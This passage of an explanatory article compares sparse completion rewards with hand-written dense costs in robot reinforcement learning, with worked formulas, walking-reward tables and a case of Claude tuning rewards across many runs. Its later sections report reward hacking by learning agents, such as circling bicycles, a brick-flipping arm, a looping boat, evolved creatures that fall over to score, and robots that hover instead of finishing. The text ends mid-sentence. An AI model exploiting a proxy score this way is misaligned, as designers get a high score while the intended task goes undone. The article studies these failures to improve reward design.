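# Sparse completion rewards and hand-written dense costs in robot learning

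## Rewards, costs and the difference between sparse and dense

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to get better scores. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, grasp objects, fold laundry and assemble boxes, and for each task someone has to decide how to compute the score. A *sparse* signal scores only completion, such as whether a shirt is folded. A *dense* signal uses a formula to score every moment of the attempt from measured quantities such as distance, speed or effort. Researchers disagree about which one a robot should learn from.

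### The basic vocabulary

An attempt at a task is an *episode*, which consists of many short time steps. At each step the robot is in some *state*, which for an arm includes the angles and speeds of its joints and the position of its target. The robot takes an *action*, such as applying a torque to each joint. This leads to a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network to increase the rewards. Formally, this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state, a reward function and a discount factor.

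The discount factor, γ, enters because the learner has to care about more than the next step. It maximises the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

When the discount factor γ is 1, rewards at every step count equally, but when it is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The robot then gets a higher return by collecting the reward sooner. Many algorithms also learn a *value function*, which estimates the future return from a given state if the robot keeps following its current policy. The learner can use this estimate to judge an action before the episode ends, because a move into a state with a much lower value was probably a mistake.

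Control engineers tend to write *costs*, which a controller minimises, where machine-learning researchers write rewards. The two differ only in sign, so a cost of 0.2 is a reward of −0.2. Robotics papers use both.

### One reaching task, three formulas

A standard exercise shows how much freedom the designer has. An arm with two joints moves in a plane, and its fingertip has to reach a round target at a random position. The policy observes the fingertip's position and velocity and the vector from fingertip to target, and its actions are the torques at the two joints. The designer wants the arm to get to the target quickly and remain there. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this one wish in three ways:

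- **Guiding reward.** The arm receives 1 on every step that the fingertip is in the target, and otherwise minus the distance between them, $-\lVert x_{\text{goal}} - x_{\text{pos}} \rVert$. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps.
- **Contact reward.** The arm receives 1 on every step in the target and 0 elsewhere, again for 1,000 steps.
- **Minimum-time reward.** The arm receives −1 on every step until the fingertip arrives with near-zero velocity, which ends the episode.

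Four invented attempts illustrate the difference. The returns below are calculated with no discount, a limit of 1,000 steps in all three cases, and an average distance of 0.1 units between the arm and its target while the arm is on its way there.

| What the arm does | Guiding | Contact | Minimum-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target after 40 steps and stays | 956 | 960 | −40 |
| Reaches the target after 80 steps and stays | 912 | 920 | −80 |
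| Hovers 0.1 units away throughout | −100 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Hovers 0.2 units away throughout | −200 | 0 | −1,000 |

All three formulas rank the quick arrival above the slow one. Only the guiding reward gives the two failures different values, which makes it useful for training a robot that has not yet succeeded.

The formulas also differ in which parts of the arm's movement affect the score. To maximise the guiding reward, the arm has to keep its fingertip near the target on the way there as well as at the end, so the route matters. The contact reward counts only the steps the fingertip spends inside the target, whatever route it took. The minimum-time reward depends only on when the arm arrives. The episode ends on arrival, so the arm earns nothing for staying at the target. Instead, it has to slow to near-zero velocity there before the episode will end, and an arm that sweeps through at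 speed keeps losing a point per step.

A minimum-time episode would never end if the arm never reached the target. Vasan and colleagues therefore set a time limit. When it runs out, they move the arm to a new starting position, leave the target where it is, and subtract a penalty for the time the reset takes. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of −385.

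### The minimum-time cost under other names

The same signal turns up in the literature in several notations. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, present an algorithm that learns from a few imperfect demonstrations and a cost that marks only completion. For a state $x$, an action $u$ and a set of goal states $\mathcal{G}$, the cost is

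$$C(x,u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is outside } \mathcal{G} \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is inside } \mathcal{G}. \end{cases}$$

Summed over an episode, this cost is the number of steps the robot spends outside the goal. If the robot enters the goal after $N$ steps and stays there, its total cost is $N$ and its total under the minimum-time reward is $-N$, so the two differ only in sign. Thananjeyan and colleagues equate their problem with shortest-time control, the classical engineering problem of bringing a system to a goal as fast as possible, except that their robot starts without a model of its dynamics.

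Their episodes, however, do not end on arrival. They run to a fixed length $T$, and a robot that leaves the goal incurs the cost again. With $T$ fixed, spending the fewest steps outside the goal is the same as spending the most steps inside it, so this cost is also equivalent to the contact reward, which is $1 - C$. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes nothing when all episodes are equally long, but it can change the task when their lengths vary, so the rule for ending an episode is as much a part of the task as the formula. In the minimum-time task, for example, arrival ends the episode. If 1 is added to the reward of every step, each step scores 0, and an arm that needs 900 steps does as well as one that needs 40.

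Several recent systems give a single reward of 1 on success. *BEE* (2026) trains real robots to plug in a phone charger, hang up a snack and put a bowl on a plate. The reward is 0 until an operator presses a button to mark completion, when it becomes 1 and the episode ends. *RL Token* (2026) also relies on a human supervisor, who labels each episode a success or failure when it ends. Without a discount, this kind of reward gives fast and slow successes the same return. With a discount, a success on step $N$ returns $\gamma^{N-1}$, while the minimum-time reward of $-1$ per step returns $-(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$. The second is an increasing linear function of the first, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, time limits aside. Vasan and colleagues prefer the minimum-time reward partly because it favors speed even without a discount.

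The minimum-time form is widely used. The simulated Fetch arm and Shadow Hand tasks in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) give a reward of 0 when the robot has achieved the goal and −1 otherwise, which is the cost of Thananjeyan and colleagues with its sign reversed. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry and make espresso using a reward of −1 per step, 0 on the last step of a successful episode and a large penalty on the last step of a failed one. For an attempt that is going to succeed, their value function therefore estimates minus the number of steps remaining. They rescale it to lie between −1 and 0 so that short and long tasks are comparable.

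### Between sparse and dense

Two signals that rank every policy identically can still differ in how fast a robot learns from them. Koenig and Simmons showed this in 1993 for Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) summarises the argument. If every entry starts at zero and the only reward is a 1 at the goal, the table stays at zero and the learner wanders at random until it first reaches the goal, which can take time exponential in the number of states. If every step instead gives a reward of -1, any action the learner has tried looks worse than one it has not, so it keeps trying new ones and reaches the goal within a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The analysis assumes a finite table and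 deterministic moves. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has neither, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

Sowerby and colleagues reproduced the effect on a row of 60 states, with the start at one end and the goal at the other, and found that more frequent feedback helped only when the rewards were well chosen. They first placed sub-goals at every third state, 19 in all. When every sub-goal had the same slightly better reward (−0.7, against −1 for ordinary states), the learner was slower than with only a goal reward and a step penalty. When the sub-goal rewards rose towards the goal, it was much faster than with equal ones. They then gave every state its own reward, keeping the intermediate rewards negative so that the learner would not come to prefer those states to the goal. A second fully dense reward, which they picked because it left almost no difference in value between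 the best action and the next best, performed much worse than the first.

"Sparse" and "dense" are the ends of a scale. *DrS* (2024), a method for learning dense rewards for tasks with several stages, finds no strict definition of a dense reward in the literature and describes it as feedback that is more frequent and immediate than a signal on completion. *Tiered Reward* (2022) is in the middle of the scale, with rewards arranged in a series of tiers. It finds that adding tiers can speed up learning in small tabular problems.

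A single project may also use both sparse and dense rewards. In *BEE*'s fourth task, aligning a cloth with a target region, the reward at each step is the increase in a visual measure of alignment. Success is still binary, and requires the overlap between cloth and target to exceed 85% of the total area they cover together.

### What the two sides trade

A completion reward requires the designer to specify little more than the goal, but it makes learning difficult. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that all unsuccessful attempts have the same sum of rewards, so before the first success the robot cannot use the reward to distinguish a near miss from an attempt that was nowhere close. It has to find the goal by *exploration*, trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Even after a success, it has to work out which actions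 mattered, a problem called *credit assignment*. This is hard because an episode may contain hundreds of actions and the robot receives only a single number at the end.

A dense cost gives the learner feedback from the first step, but the designer has to build in an opinion about how to do the task. Vasan and colleagues warn that guiding rewards reflect the designer's preferred behaviours and can bias the solution. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that hand-engineered dense costs are hard to design and can lead to unintended behaviour. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) acknowledges that sparse feedback slows learning badly and that a poorly conceived informative reward can teach the wrong thing.

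The second failure is usually called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the written reward while failing at what the designer intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the idea by distinguishing the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the *proxy*, which the learner optimises. The pair is *hackable* if some policy π′ has a higher expected return than another policy π under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house in which the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen matter equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, but one that counts only the attic is, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

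This standard is hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once policies may choose at random in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or scores every policy the same. The reaching arm illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the minimum-time reward is the true reward and the guiding reward is the proxy. An arm that arrives in 60 steps by a wide swing, on average 0.3 units from the target, has a guiding return of 922. An arm that arrives in 65 steps but stays within 0.1 units on average gets 928.5. The slower arm has the higher guiding return, so the pair is hackable, though few engineers would call a five-step delay a failure. If the bonus for being in the target is removed, leaving only the distance penalty, an arm can score well without ever doing the task. An arm that hovers 0.02 units short of the target for the whole episode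 scores −20, which beats the −30 of an arm that takes 300 steps to arrive, at an average distance of 0.1, and then rests on the target's centre.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to ordinary usage. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task.

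Some engineers accept the risk, keep dense costs and try to design them better. Others, including Vasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues, signal only completion and look for ways to make that learnable, through demonstrations or enough experience of the right kind. A third group wants feedback at every step without a hand-written formula. These researchers either derive the feedback mathematically from the task or train a model to score progress from images, as *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. Researchers also disagree about whether completion signals are themselves safe from hacking.

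## Why designers write dense costs by hand

Theorists have developed many ways for a robot to explore without hints, but much practical work doesn't use them. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) argue that practitioners prefer to put their knowledge of a task into the reward because even the best general-purpose exploration method has to visit every state at least once in the worst case, which can take too long to be practical. A designer who knows roughly where the goal is can write a reward that spares the robot most of the search.

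### The wait for a first success

Suppose a robot moves at random in episodes of 15 seconds and completes its task once in every 1,000 episodes. On average, it needs about four hours to succeed for the first time. If random motion succeeds once in a million episodes, the average wait is about 174 days of continuous operation, and 37% of robots would still have no success after that time. The odds get worse quickly as tasks get longer. If a task has two steps and random motion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one right, it gets both right once in a million episodes. A third such step raises the average wait to about 475 years.

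A physical robot may break before it earns a completion reward. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that extensive trial and error can damage a legged robot.

Simulation can gather experience much faster than a physical robot. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal by simulating 4,096 copies at once on a single graphics processor. They updated the policy 1,500 times in under 20 minutes, using 98,304 steps for each update. At 50 steps per simulated second, that is 34 days of experience. At the same speed, a million 15-second episodes would take less than two hours, so the exploration argument is much weaker for tasks of that difficulty when a good simulator exists. The three-step task would still take about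 70 days.

Until the first success, the robot also learns almost nothing from its failures. Jiao, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems*, derive the update that underlies many learning algorithms for robots. After $M$ attempts, the learner changes the parameters $\theta$ of its policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\gamma^t R_t^j\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^j \mid o_t^j).$$

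The gradient on the right is the change that would make action $a_t$ more likely when the robot observes $o_t$. The learner multiplies it by $R_t$, the return from that step onwards, so actions followed by high returns become more likely. If every return is 0, the sum is 0 and the policy does not change. A reward of −1 per step does not solve this problem, because the contributions of equally long failures cancel on average. A distance cost prevents this cancellation, so even the first batch of failures improves the policy.

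Some simulators speed up learning by calculating how a small change in an action would alter the robot's later motion, so the learner can follow the slope of the reward directly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) train quadrotor drones this way in *E2E-Fly*. The method needs a reward with a slope, but a success-or-failure signal is flat almost everywhere. Sun and colleagues list this as a drawback of sparse rewards, along with hard exploration and the amount of data they require. They add that most quadrotor tasks can use sparse and dense rewards together. In drone racing, for example, designers typically combine a reward for progress with a crash penalty and a bonus for success.

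### Finding the actions that mattered

Credit assignment gets harder as episodes get longer, and a 20-second episode in Rudin and colleagues' work contains 1,000 actions. With a single reward at the end, the update above makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, including the mistakes. It takes many attempts to separate the useful actions from the mistakes. A dense cost shortens this process because a stumble lowers the reward within a few steps.

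A dense cost also lets the learner give little weight to distant rewards. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoid robots to walk at a commanded velocity and found that a low discount factor of 0.97 helped. With this setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of an immediate one. The robot can still learn because its reward at every step reflects how well it is following the command. If its only reward came at the end of a 1,000-step episode, that reward would count for practically nothing at the start.

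*Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (Mataric, 1994) made an early case for richer rewards, and *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mataric, 1996) summarised the approach. Mataric proposed rewarding a robot for each of its goals separately and adding *progress estimators*, functions that reward or punish it according to measurable progress towards a particular goal. In one experiment, four wheeled robots had to collect pucks and bring them home. Each robot had to learn which of five ready-made behaviours, such as searching or homing, suited each combination of four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it was holding a puck.

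That makes only 16 combinations, so in theory the task should have been easy. In practice the robots could not explore the combinations quickly or evenly, because their surroundings were noisy and other robots kept interfering. Mataric compared her full reward with a version that had no progress estimators and with Q-learning that rewarded a robot only for dropping a puck at home. She concluded that building knowledge of the task into the reward makes learning possible in such settings and speeds it up. One of her reasons was that progress estimators help with credit assignment, because they make it less likely that a robot is rewarded for behaving badly and reaching the goal by luck.

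### How much a good hint saves

Gupta and colleagues derive a mathematical bound on the savings. Their learner faces a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, in episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. They treat the same position at two different times as two states. They measure *regret*, the total return the learner loses over $T$ episodes by not following the best policy from the start. They begin with an existing algorithm, UCBVI, which counts how often it has tried each action in each state. To explore, UCBVI adds a bonus to the actions it has tried least and plans as if the bonuses were real rewards.

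The designer's hint is a function $\widetilde V(s)$, a rough guess at the best return available from each state. The guess may be too low, but only by a limited factor. For some number $\beta \ge 1$, the true best return $V^*(s)$ must satisfy

$$V^*(s) \le \beta\,\widetilde V(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The modified algorithm scales the exploration bonus by the hint $\widetilde V$, so it explores unpromising states less. It also caps its own estimate of each state's value at $\beta\widetilde V(s)$.

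The cap allows the learner to abandon whole regions. Imagine a robot at a fork in a maze, where the best possible return is 10 and the hint implies that the left passage can yield at most 6. After a limited number of tries, the learner's estimate for the left passage falls below 10 and it stops going left. It then never again visits the states that lie only beyond that passage. If $S_{\text{remain}}$ is the set of states that the hint cannot rule out, the main part of the regret is at most of order

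$$H\,\beta\,\widetilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\widetilde V_{\max}$ is the largest value of the guess. The rest grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Without a hint, the corresponding bound has all the states $|S|$ in place of $S_{\text{remain}}$ and the horizon $H$ in place of $\beta\widetilde V_{\max}$. Dividing by $T$ shows that the number of episodes needed to bring the average loss below a given level is proportional to $|S_{\text{remain}}|$. For a robot that starts in the middle of a maze, a hint that rules out the wrong half therefore halves the number of episodes that the bound requires.

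Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated mazes. The hint helped a lot when the maze had a long corridor leading the wrong way, but much less in a single corridor, where all exploration goes in the same direction. Very inaccurate hints slowed learning, especially in mazes with few routes to the goal.

This is good evidence that prior knowledge helps, but weaker evidence for dense costs as engineers write them. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm uses the hint to guide exploration and limit the estimates, but never adds it to the reward, so the learner still maximises the original return. Engineers usually put their hints in the reward, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge may bias the result. The tests also favoured the method, because the hints were the correct values multiplied by random factors. A designer who writes "minus the distance to the target" has no guarantee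 that it is within any fixed factor of the correct value.

### Planning over a short horizon

Some robots plan their actions with *model predictive control*. The controller uses a model of the robot to compare short sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again from the new state. Suppose it plans 20 steps ahead and the goal is 100 steps away. Under a minimum-time cost of 1 per step, every plan has a total cost of 20 because none reaches the goal, so the controller cannot rank them. If it picks one at random, it will probably face the same tie at the next step.

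Now suppose the cost after each action is the number of steps left to the goal. A plan that heads straight for the goal has a total cost of 99 + 98 + … + 80 = 1,790, compared with 2,000 for standing still and 2,210 for heading directly away. The controller therefore moves towards the goal, and keeps doing so until the goal is within its 20-step horizon.

A longer horizon would also break the tie, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With only five actions available at each step, there are about 10<sup>14</sup> plans of 20 steps and about 10<sup>70</sup> plans of 100. Practical controllers sample a small number of plans, and a random sample is unlikely to include one that reaches a distant goal. Adding an estimate of the remaining cost to the end of each plan would also let the controller use a completion cost, but somebody has to write the estimate or find the data to learn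 it from.

### Wishes that completion leaves out

Even if a robot could learn easily from a completion signal, it might do the task in a way that nobody wants. *TactileStep* (2026) compares two controllers for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, one trained to place its feet gently and an existing one for hiking over rough ground. In simulation, each climbed stairs successfully in at least 99.98% of attempts. On the real robot, the hiking controller struck the stairs with about 500 newtons of force and a peak noise of 101 decibels, while the gentler one produced 350 newtons and 72 decibels. A completion signal would score the two almost equally, and a minimum-time cost would slightly favour the hiking controller, which took 5.6 seconds in simulation against 5.7 for the gentler one.

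The gentler controller also had pressure sensors in its soles, so the reward does not explain the whole difference. But in simulation, removing the soft-landing terms from the reward consistently raised the impact force. The gentler controller also used more energy, about 1,130 joules to climb the simulated stairs compared with about 800 for the hiking controller. A designer who cares about both noise and energy has to decide how much extra energy to use for quieter steps.

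A completion signal may not make sense for walking, because a robot that follows velocity commands never finishes. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) divides its walking reward into a dense task part, which scores how well the robot follows the command, and a dense style part, which discourages rocking, high torques, abrupt actions and unsafe contacts.

### A walking reward, term by term

Rudin and colleagues used nine terms to train ANYmal. In the table below, $\phi(x)=\exp(-\lVert x\rVert^2/0.25)$, which is 1 when the error $x$ is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows. They also multiplied each weight by the step length, 0.02 seconds, but the table omits this factor.

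| Term | Reward before weighting | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | $\phi$(error in horizontal velocity) | 1 | Walk in the commanded direction at the commanded speed |
| Angular velocity tracking | $\phi$(error in turning rate) | 0.5 | Turn as commanded |
| Linear velocity penalty | −(vertical velocity)² | 4 | Avoid bouncing |
| Angular velocity penalty | −(roll and pitch rates)² | 0.05 | Keep the body from rocking |
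| Joint motion | −(joint accelerations)² − (joint velocities)² | 0.001 | Move smoothly |
| Joint torques | −(torques)² | 0.00002 | Limit effort |
| Action rate | −(rate of change of joint targets)² | 0.25 | Avoid jerky commands |
| Collisions | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 | Keep knees and shanks off the terrain, and feet off vertical surfaces |
| Feet air time | Sum over feet of (time in the air − 0.5 s) | 2 | Take longer steps |

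The weights set the trade-offs between quantities with different units. A robot that is 0.1 m/s off the commanded velocity receives a linear tracking reward of 0.96, while one that is 0.5 m/s off receives 0.37. A vertical speed of 0.5 m/s incurs a penalty of 4 × 0.25 = 1, which cancels the whole reward for perfect linear tracking. The penalty for a collision is only 0.001, although contact between the robot's body and the ground counts as a crash and ends the episode. Physics does not determine any of these weights. Rudin and colleagues say they included the air-time term partly because longer steps look better.

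With the reward terms in place, the robot always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low. The researchers tuned the weights until it walked acceptably, and the policy worked on the real robot. The same reward worked for an older ANYmal and for one carrying an arm. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they had to reduce the torque penalty, and for the two-legged robot Cassie, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot.

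Later designers have kept much of this formula, though its terms carry over between robots better than its weights do. *FT-WBC* (2026), a controller for legged robots with arms, keeps the weights of 1 and 0.5 for the two tracking terms. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses the same tracking function but gives those terms weights of 1.5 and 0.75 on three Unitree quadrupeds. Its torque penalty has a weight of 0.0002 on the quadrupeds, while the weight for knee and ankle torques on the G1 humanoid is more than 1,000 times smaller.

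Humanoid rewards often grew to more than 20 terms, which made them hard to tune. Seo and colleagues cut theirs to fewer than ten, adding a term only when they found it necessary:

- Rewards for tracking the commanded velocity and turning rate drive the robot to walk.
- A foot-height term guides the swinging leg.
- A penalty for departing from a default pose prevents extreme joint angles.
- Penalties on the feet keep them parallel and stop them from crossing.
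- A reward for every step without a fall encourages the robot to stay up.
- Penalties for tilting keep the torso upright.
- A penalty on rapid changes of action smooths the motion.

They handled some other goals outside the reward. An episode ended when any part of the robot except its feet touched the ground, and mirrored training data encouraged a symmetrical gait. They also increased the penalties gradually as the robot learned to stay up for longer, so erratic movements early in training were penalized less. They used nearly the same terms to train two different humanoids with three learning algorithms. Having fewer terms also let them try many settings quickly.

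### Writing, training, watching and rewriting

Designers rarely get a reward like this right on the first attempt. They write the terms, train a policy, watch what the robot does, and adjust the terms or weights to correct it. Sun and colleagues say that reward design for quadrotors still relies heavily on heuristic tuning and expert knowledge. Faster simulation has made this repetition practical. Rudin and colleagues compare their 20 minutes of training with the 120 hours needed by an earlier system for rough terrain. Seventy runs, one after another, would take about a day at 20 minutes each and almost a year at 120 hours each.

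In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) kept an unusually full record of the process. They wanted a simulated four-legged robot to follow velocity commands over rough ground. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did most of the work under human direction, in more than 70 runs arranged in 14 waves. In each wave it read the logs, guessed what was limiting the robot's performance, changed the reward or the terrain, started new runs and stopped those that weren't making progress.

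In the first wave, penalties on posture and movement cancelled the reward for tracking almost immediately, and the robot made little progress. In the seventh, Claude copied four new terms from a publicly available project, including rewards for a diagonal gait and left-right symmetry. Some of the first settings were so harsh that in one run every episode ended with the robot's body on the ground. Moderate penalties and stronger rewards for gait and tracking fixed this in the eighth wave, when the robot survived 97% of episodes with a velocity error of 0.29. Four more waves of adjustments reduced the error to 0.263, though the last two brought no improvement. Apart from the problems with the reward, many runs hung because the simulator could not handle boxes and stairs.

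The average reward rose from about 7 in the first wave to 116 in the eighth, but the reward terms and their weights changed in between, so the two totals cannot be compared directly. The velocity error is a better guide. In the thirteenth wave, Claude raised the tracking weights again, but the robot did not track any better. A designer therefore needs some measure of success other than the reward, even if it is only a video of the robot.

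A learned term can reduce tuning. *T-GMP* (2026) adds a score for how closely a humanoid's movements resemble expert motion, and reports that the hand-set weights then matter much less. Designers can also remove terms after initial training. *SHOES* (2026) first trains a quadruped with the usual terms for posture and gait, then sets them all to zero while the robot adapts to new conditions. When the terms stayed in, the robot tended to stand still or walk too cautiously.

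## How dense costs produce unintended behaviour

A robot that learns from a dense cost sometimes does something its designer never intended, such as driving in circles or standing still. Either the cost formula is wrong and gives this behaviour a higher return than the intended one, or the formula ranks the intended behaviour higher and the robot has failed to find it. The designer can often tell which by estimating the return of the behaviour she wanted, from a demonstration or a rough calculation, and comparing it with the return of what the robot did. If the robot's return is higher, more training will not help and she has to change the formula. If it is lower, the robot needs a better way to search.

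A stronger learning algorithm may free a stuck robot, but it can make a wrong formula more harmful. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind review of reward hacking, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit even a slightly wrong reward, where a weaker algorithm would miss it.

The failures fall into six groups:

| Mechanism | Why the robot goes wrong | What the designer has to change |
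|---|---|---|
| Repeatable gains | It can earn the same progress many times | The formula |
| Misleading measurements | It can raise the measured quantity without doing the task | The formula |
| Lingering | It loses its steady income if it finishes | The formula, or the rule for ending an episode |
| Wrong weights | A penalty outweighs the reward for the task | The weights |
| Local optima | Every route to success lowers its score at first | The search, or the hints that guide it |
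| Simulator errors | It profits from movements that real physics rules out | The simulator |

### Progress that a robot can repeat

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for getting closer to its goal and charges it nothing for moving away. The reward has the form

$$r_t = k\,\max(0,\; d_t - d_{t+1}),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the goal at step $t$ and $k$ is a positive weight. A robot that advances a metre, retreats a metre and advances again has earned two metres' worth of reward for one metre of progress.

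In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then drive to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal in one half of the lap and 60 metres further away in the other. Under the formula above, it earns 60 metres' worth of reward per lap, even though it ends up where it began. After 17 laps, it has earned more than it would by riding the 1,000 metres to the goal.

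Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a bicycle on a row of four positions followed by a goal. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to every forward move except the last. A direct ride now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Moving forward one position and back again earns 2 − 1 = 1. With no discount and no time limit, the bicycle can repeat this lap indefinitely, and after 107 laps it has earned more than the direct ride. If the designer also subtracts 3 from every backward move, a lap earns −2, the same as before the rewards were changed. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, present a general form of this fix, called potential-based shaping.

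Randløv and Alstrøm reported the original bicycle case themselves and identified its cause. The case is a little less clear-cut than Klassen's example. At any given speed, a bicycle heading straight for the goal earns at least as much on every step as one that is circling. The flawed reward explains why circling earned anything, but the learner would have earned more by riding most of the way to the goal and circling there. Circles of a certain radius are also very stable on a bicycle, which probably made them easy to learn.

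A robot built from Lego Mindstorms parts had a similar problem in 2004. Its designers rewarded it for staying on a marked path and expected it to follow the bends, because its only actions were forward, left and right. Instead, it learned to zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two movements, and drove along the first straight stretch again and again. The designers had to add a reward for moving forward.

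Fixed bonuses have the same weakness if a robot can collect them more than once. Krakovna and colleagues describe a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It received a bonus for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled to hit the same blocks again instead of finishing the race.

### Measurements that come apart from the goal

Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they measure something that usually goes with it. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. They needed a test for whether the arm had grasped the first brick, and chose its height:

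$$\text{grasp} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the brick is more than 3 cm above the table} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The grasping reward was based on the brick's height, on the assumption that the brick could only be high enough if the arm was holding it. But one version of the reward measured the height of the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the reward by flipping the brick over without holding it.

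*Specification gaming*, by Krakovna and colleagues, popularised the case and identified the point as the brick's bottom face. When a brick lies upside down, this face is on top, as far above the table as the brick is tall. The arm received a fixed reward once the face was above 3 cm. Krakovna explained this in a comment on the article, correcting the impression it gives that the arm earned more the higher it raised the face. A reader had asked why the arm did not put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the face further. Doing so would have been harder and earned the same reward, which explains why the arm stopped at flipping.

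Popov and colleagues report the flipping and show it in a video, but they do not say how often it happened. It is less clear whether flipping was the best policy under the written reward. The final version of the reward gives the arm 0.25 per step for grasping and 1 per step once the bricks are stacked. If the same values applied when the arm flipped the brick, proper stacking would still have earned four times as much per step as flipping. The faulty test rewarded flipping as much as grasping, and the arm got no further.

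In some cases from evolutionary algorithms, the cheat is the better solution. These algorithms generate many designs, score each one with a *fitness function* and produce variations of the best. In 1994, Karl Sims used one to evolve simulated creatures made of connected blocks, varying both their bodies and their controllers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts what happened when he scored the creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. This score is the sum of the speeds at each step divided by the number of steps, so it amounts to a dense reward without a discount.

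Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. A uniform pole that tips over about a fixed base moves its centre sideways by half its height, so a 10-metre pole averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds without any ability to walk, and a 20-metre pole averages twice that. Sims prevented this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring its movement.

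Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jumped, but twice got creatures that scored well without jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced proper jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that rose about 7 cm off the ground, but others produced tall towers that did not move. He then scored the height of whichever block had started lowest, which a motionless tower could not raise. The scores of some creatures improved almost tenfold, but when Krcah watched them, he saw a long pole with a heavy head on top. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air as it turned over.

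Lehman and colleagues collected these stories through mailing lists for researchers in the field. They received 90 submissions and published 32, with the contributors as co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. But the organisers picked them as a "greatest hits" collection, so they show that such things happen but not how often. Several of the cheats also depend on a body that can change its shape, and a walking robot cannot grow taller to score better, although it can fall forwards.

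### Hovering near the finish

A robot may earn more reward by not finishing its task if it is rewarded on every step and finishing ends the episode. Suppose an episode lasts at most 100 steps, with no discount, and the robot takes 30 steps to reach its target, earning 15 on the way. Finishing adds a bonus of 20 and ends the episode, for a total of 35. If the robot instead hovers beside the target, it earns 0.9 on each of the remaining 70 steps, which adds 63 for a total of 78.

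Hovering is therefore more than twice as good as finishing. The robot has to earn the same 15 on the approach either way, so the bonus must exceed 63 before finishing is worthwhile. In general, with a limit of $T$ steps, the bonus $B$ has to satisfy

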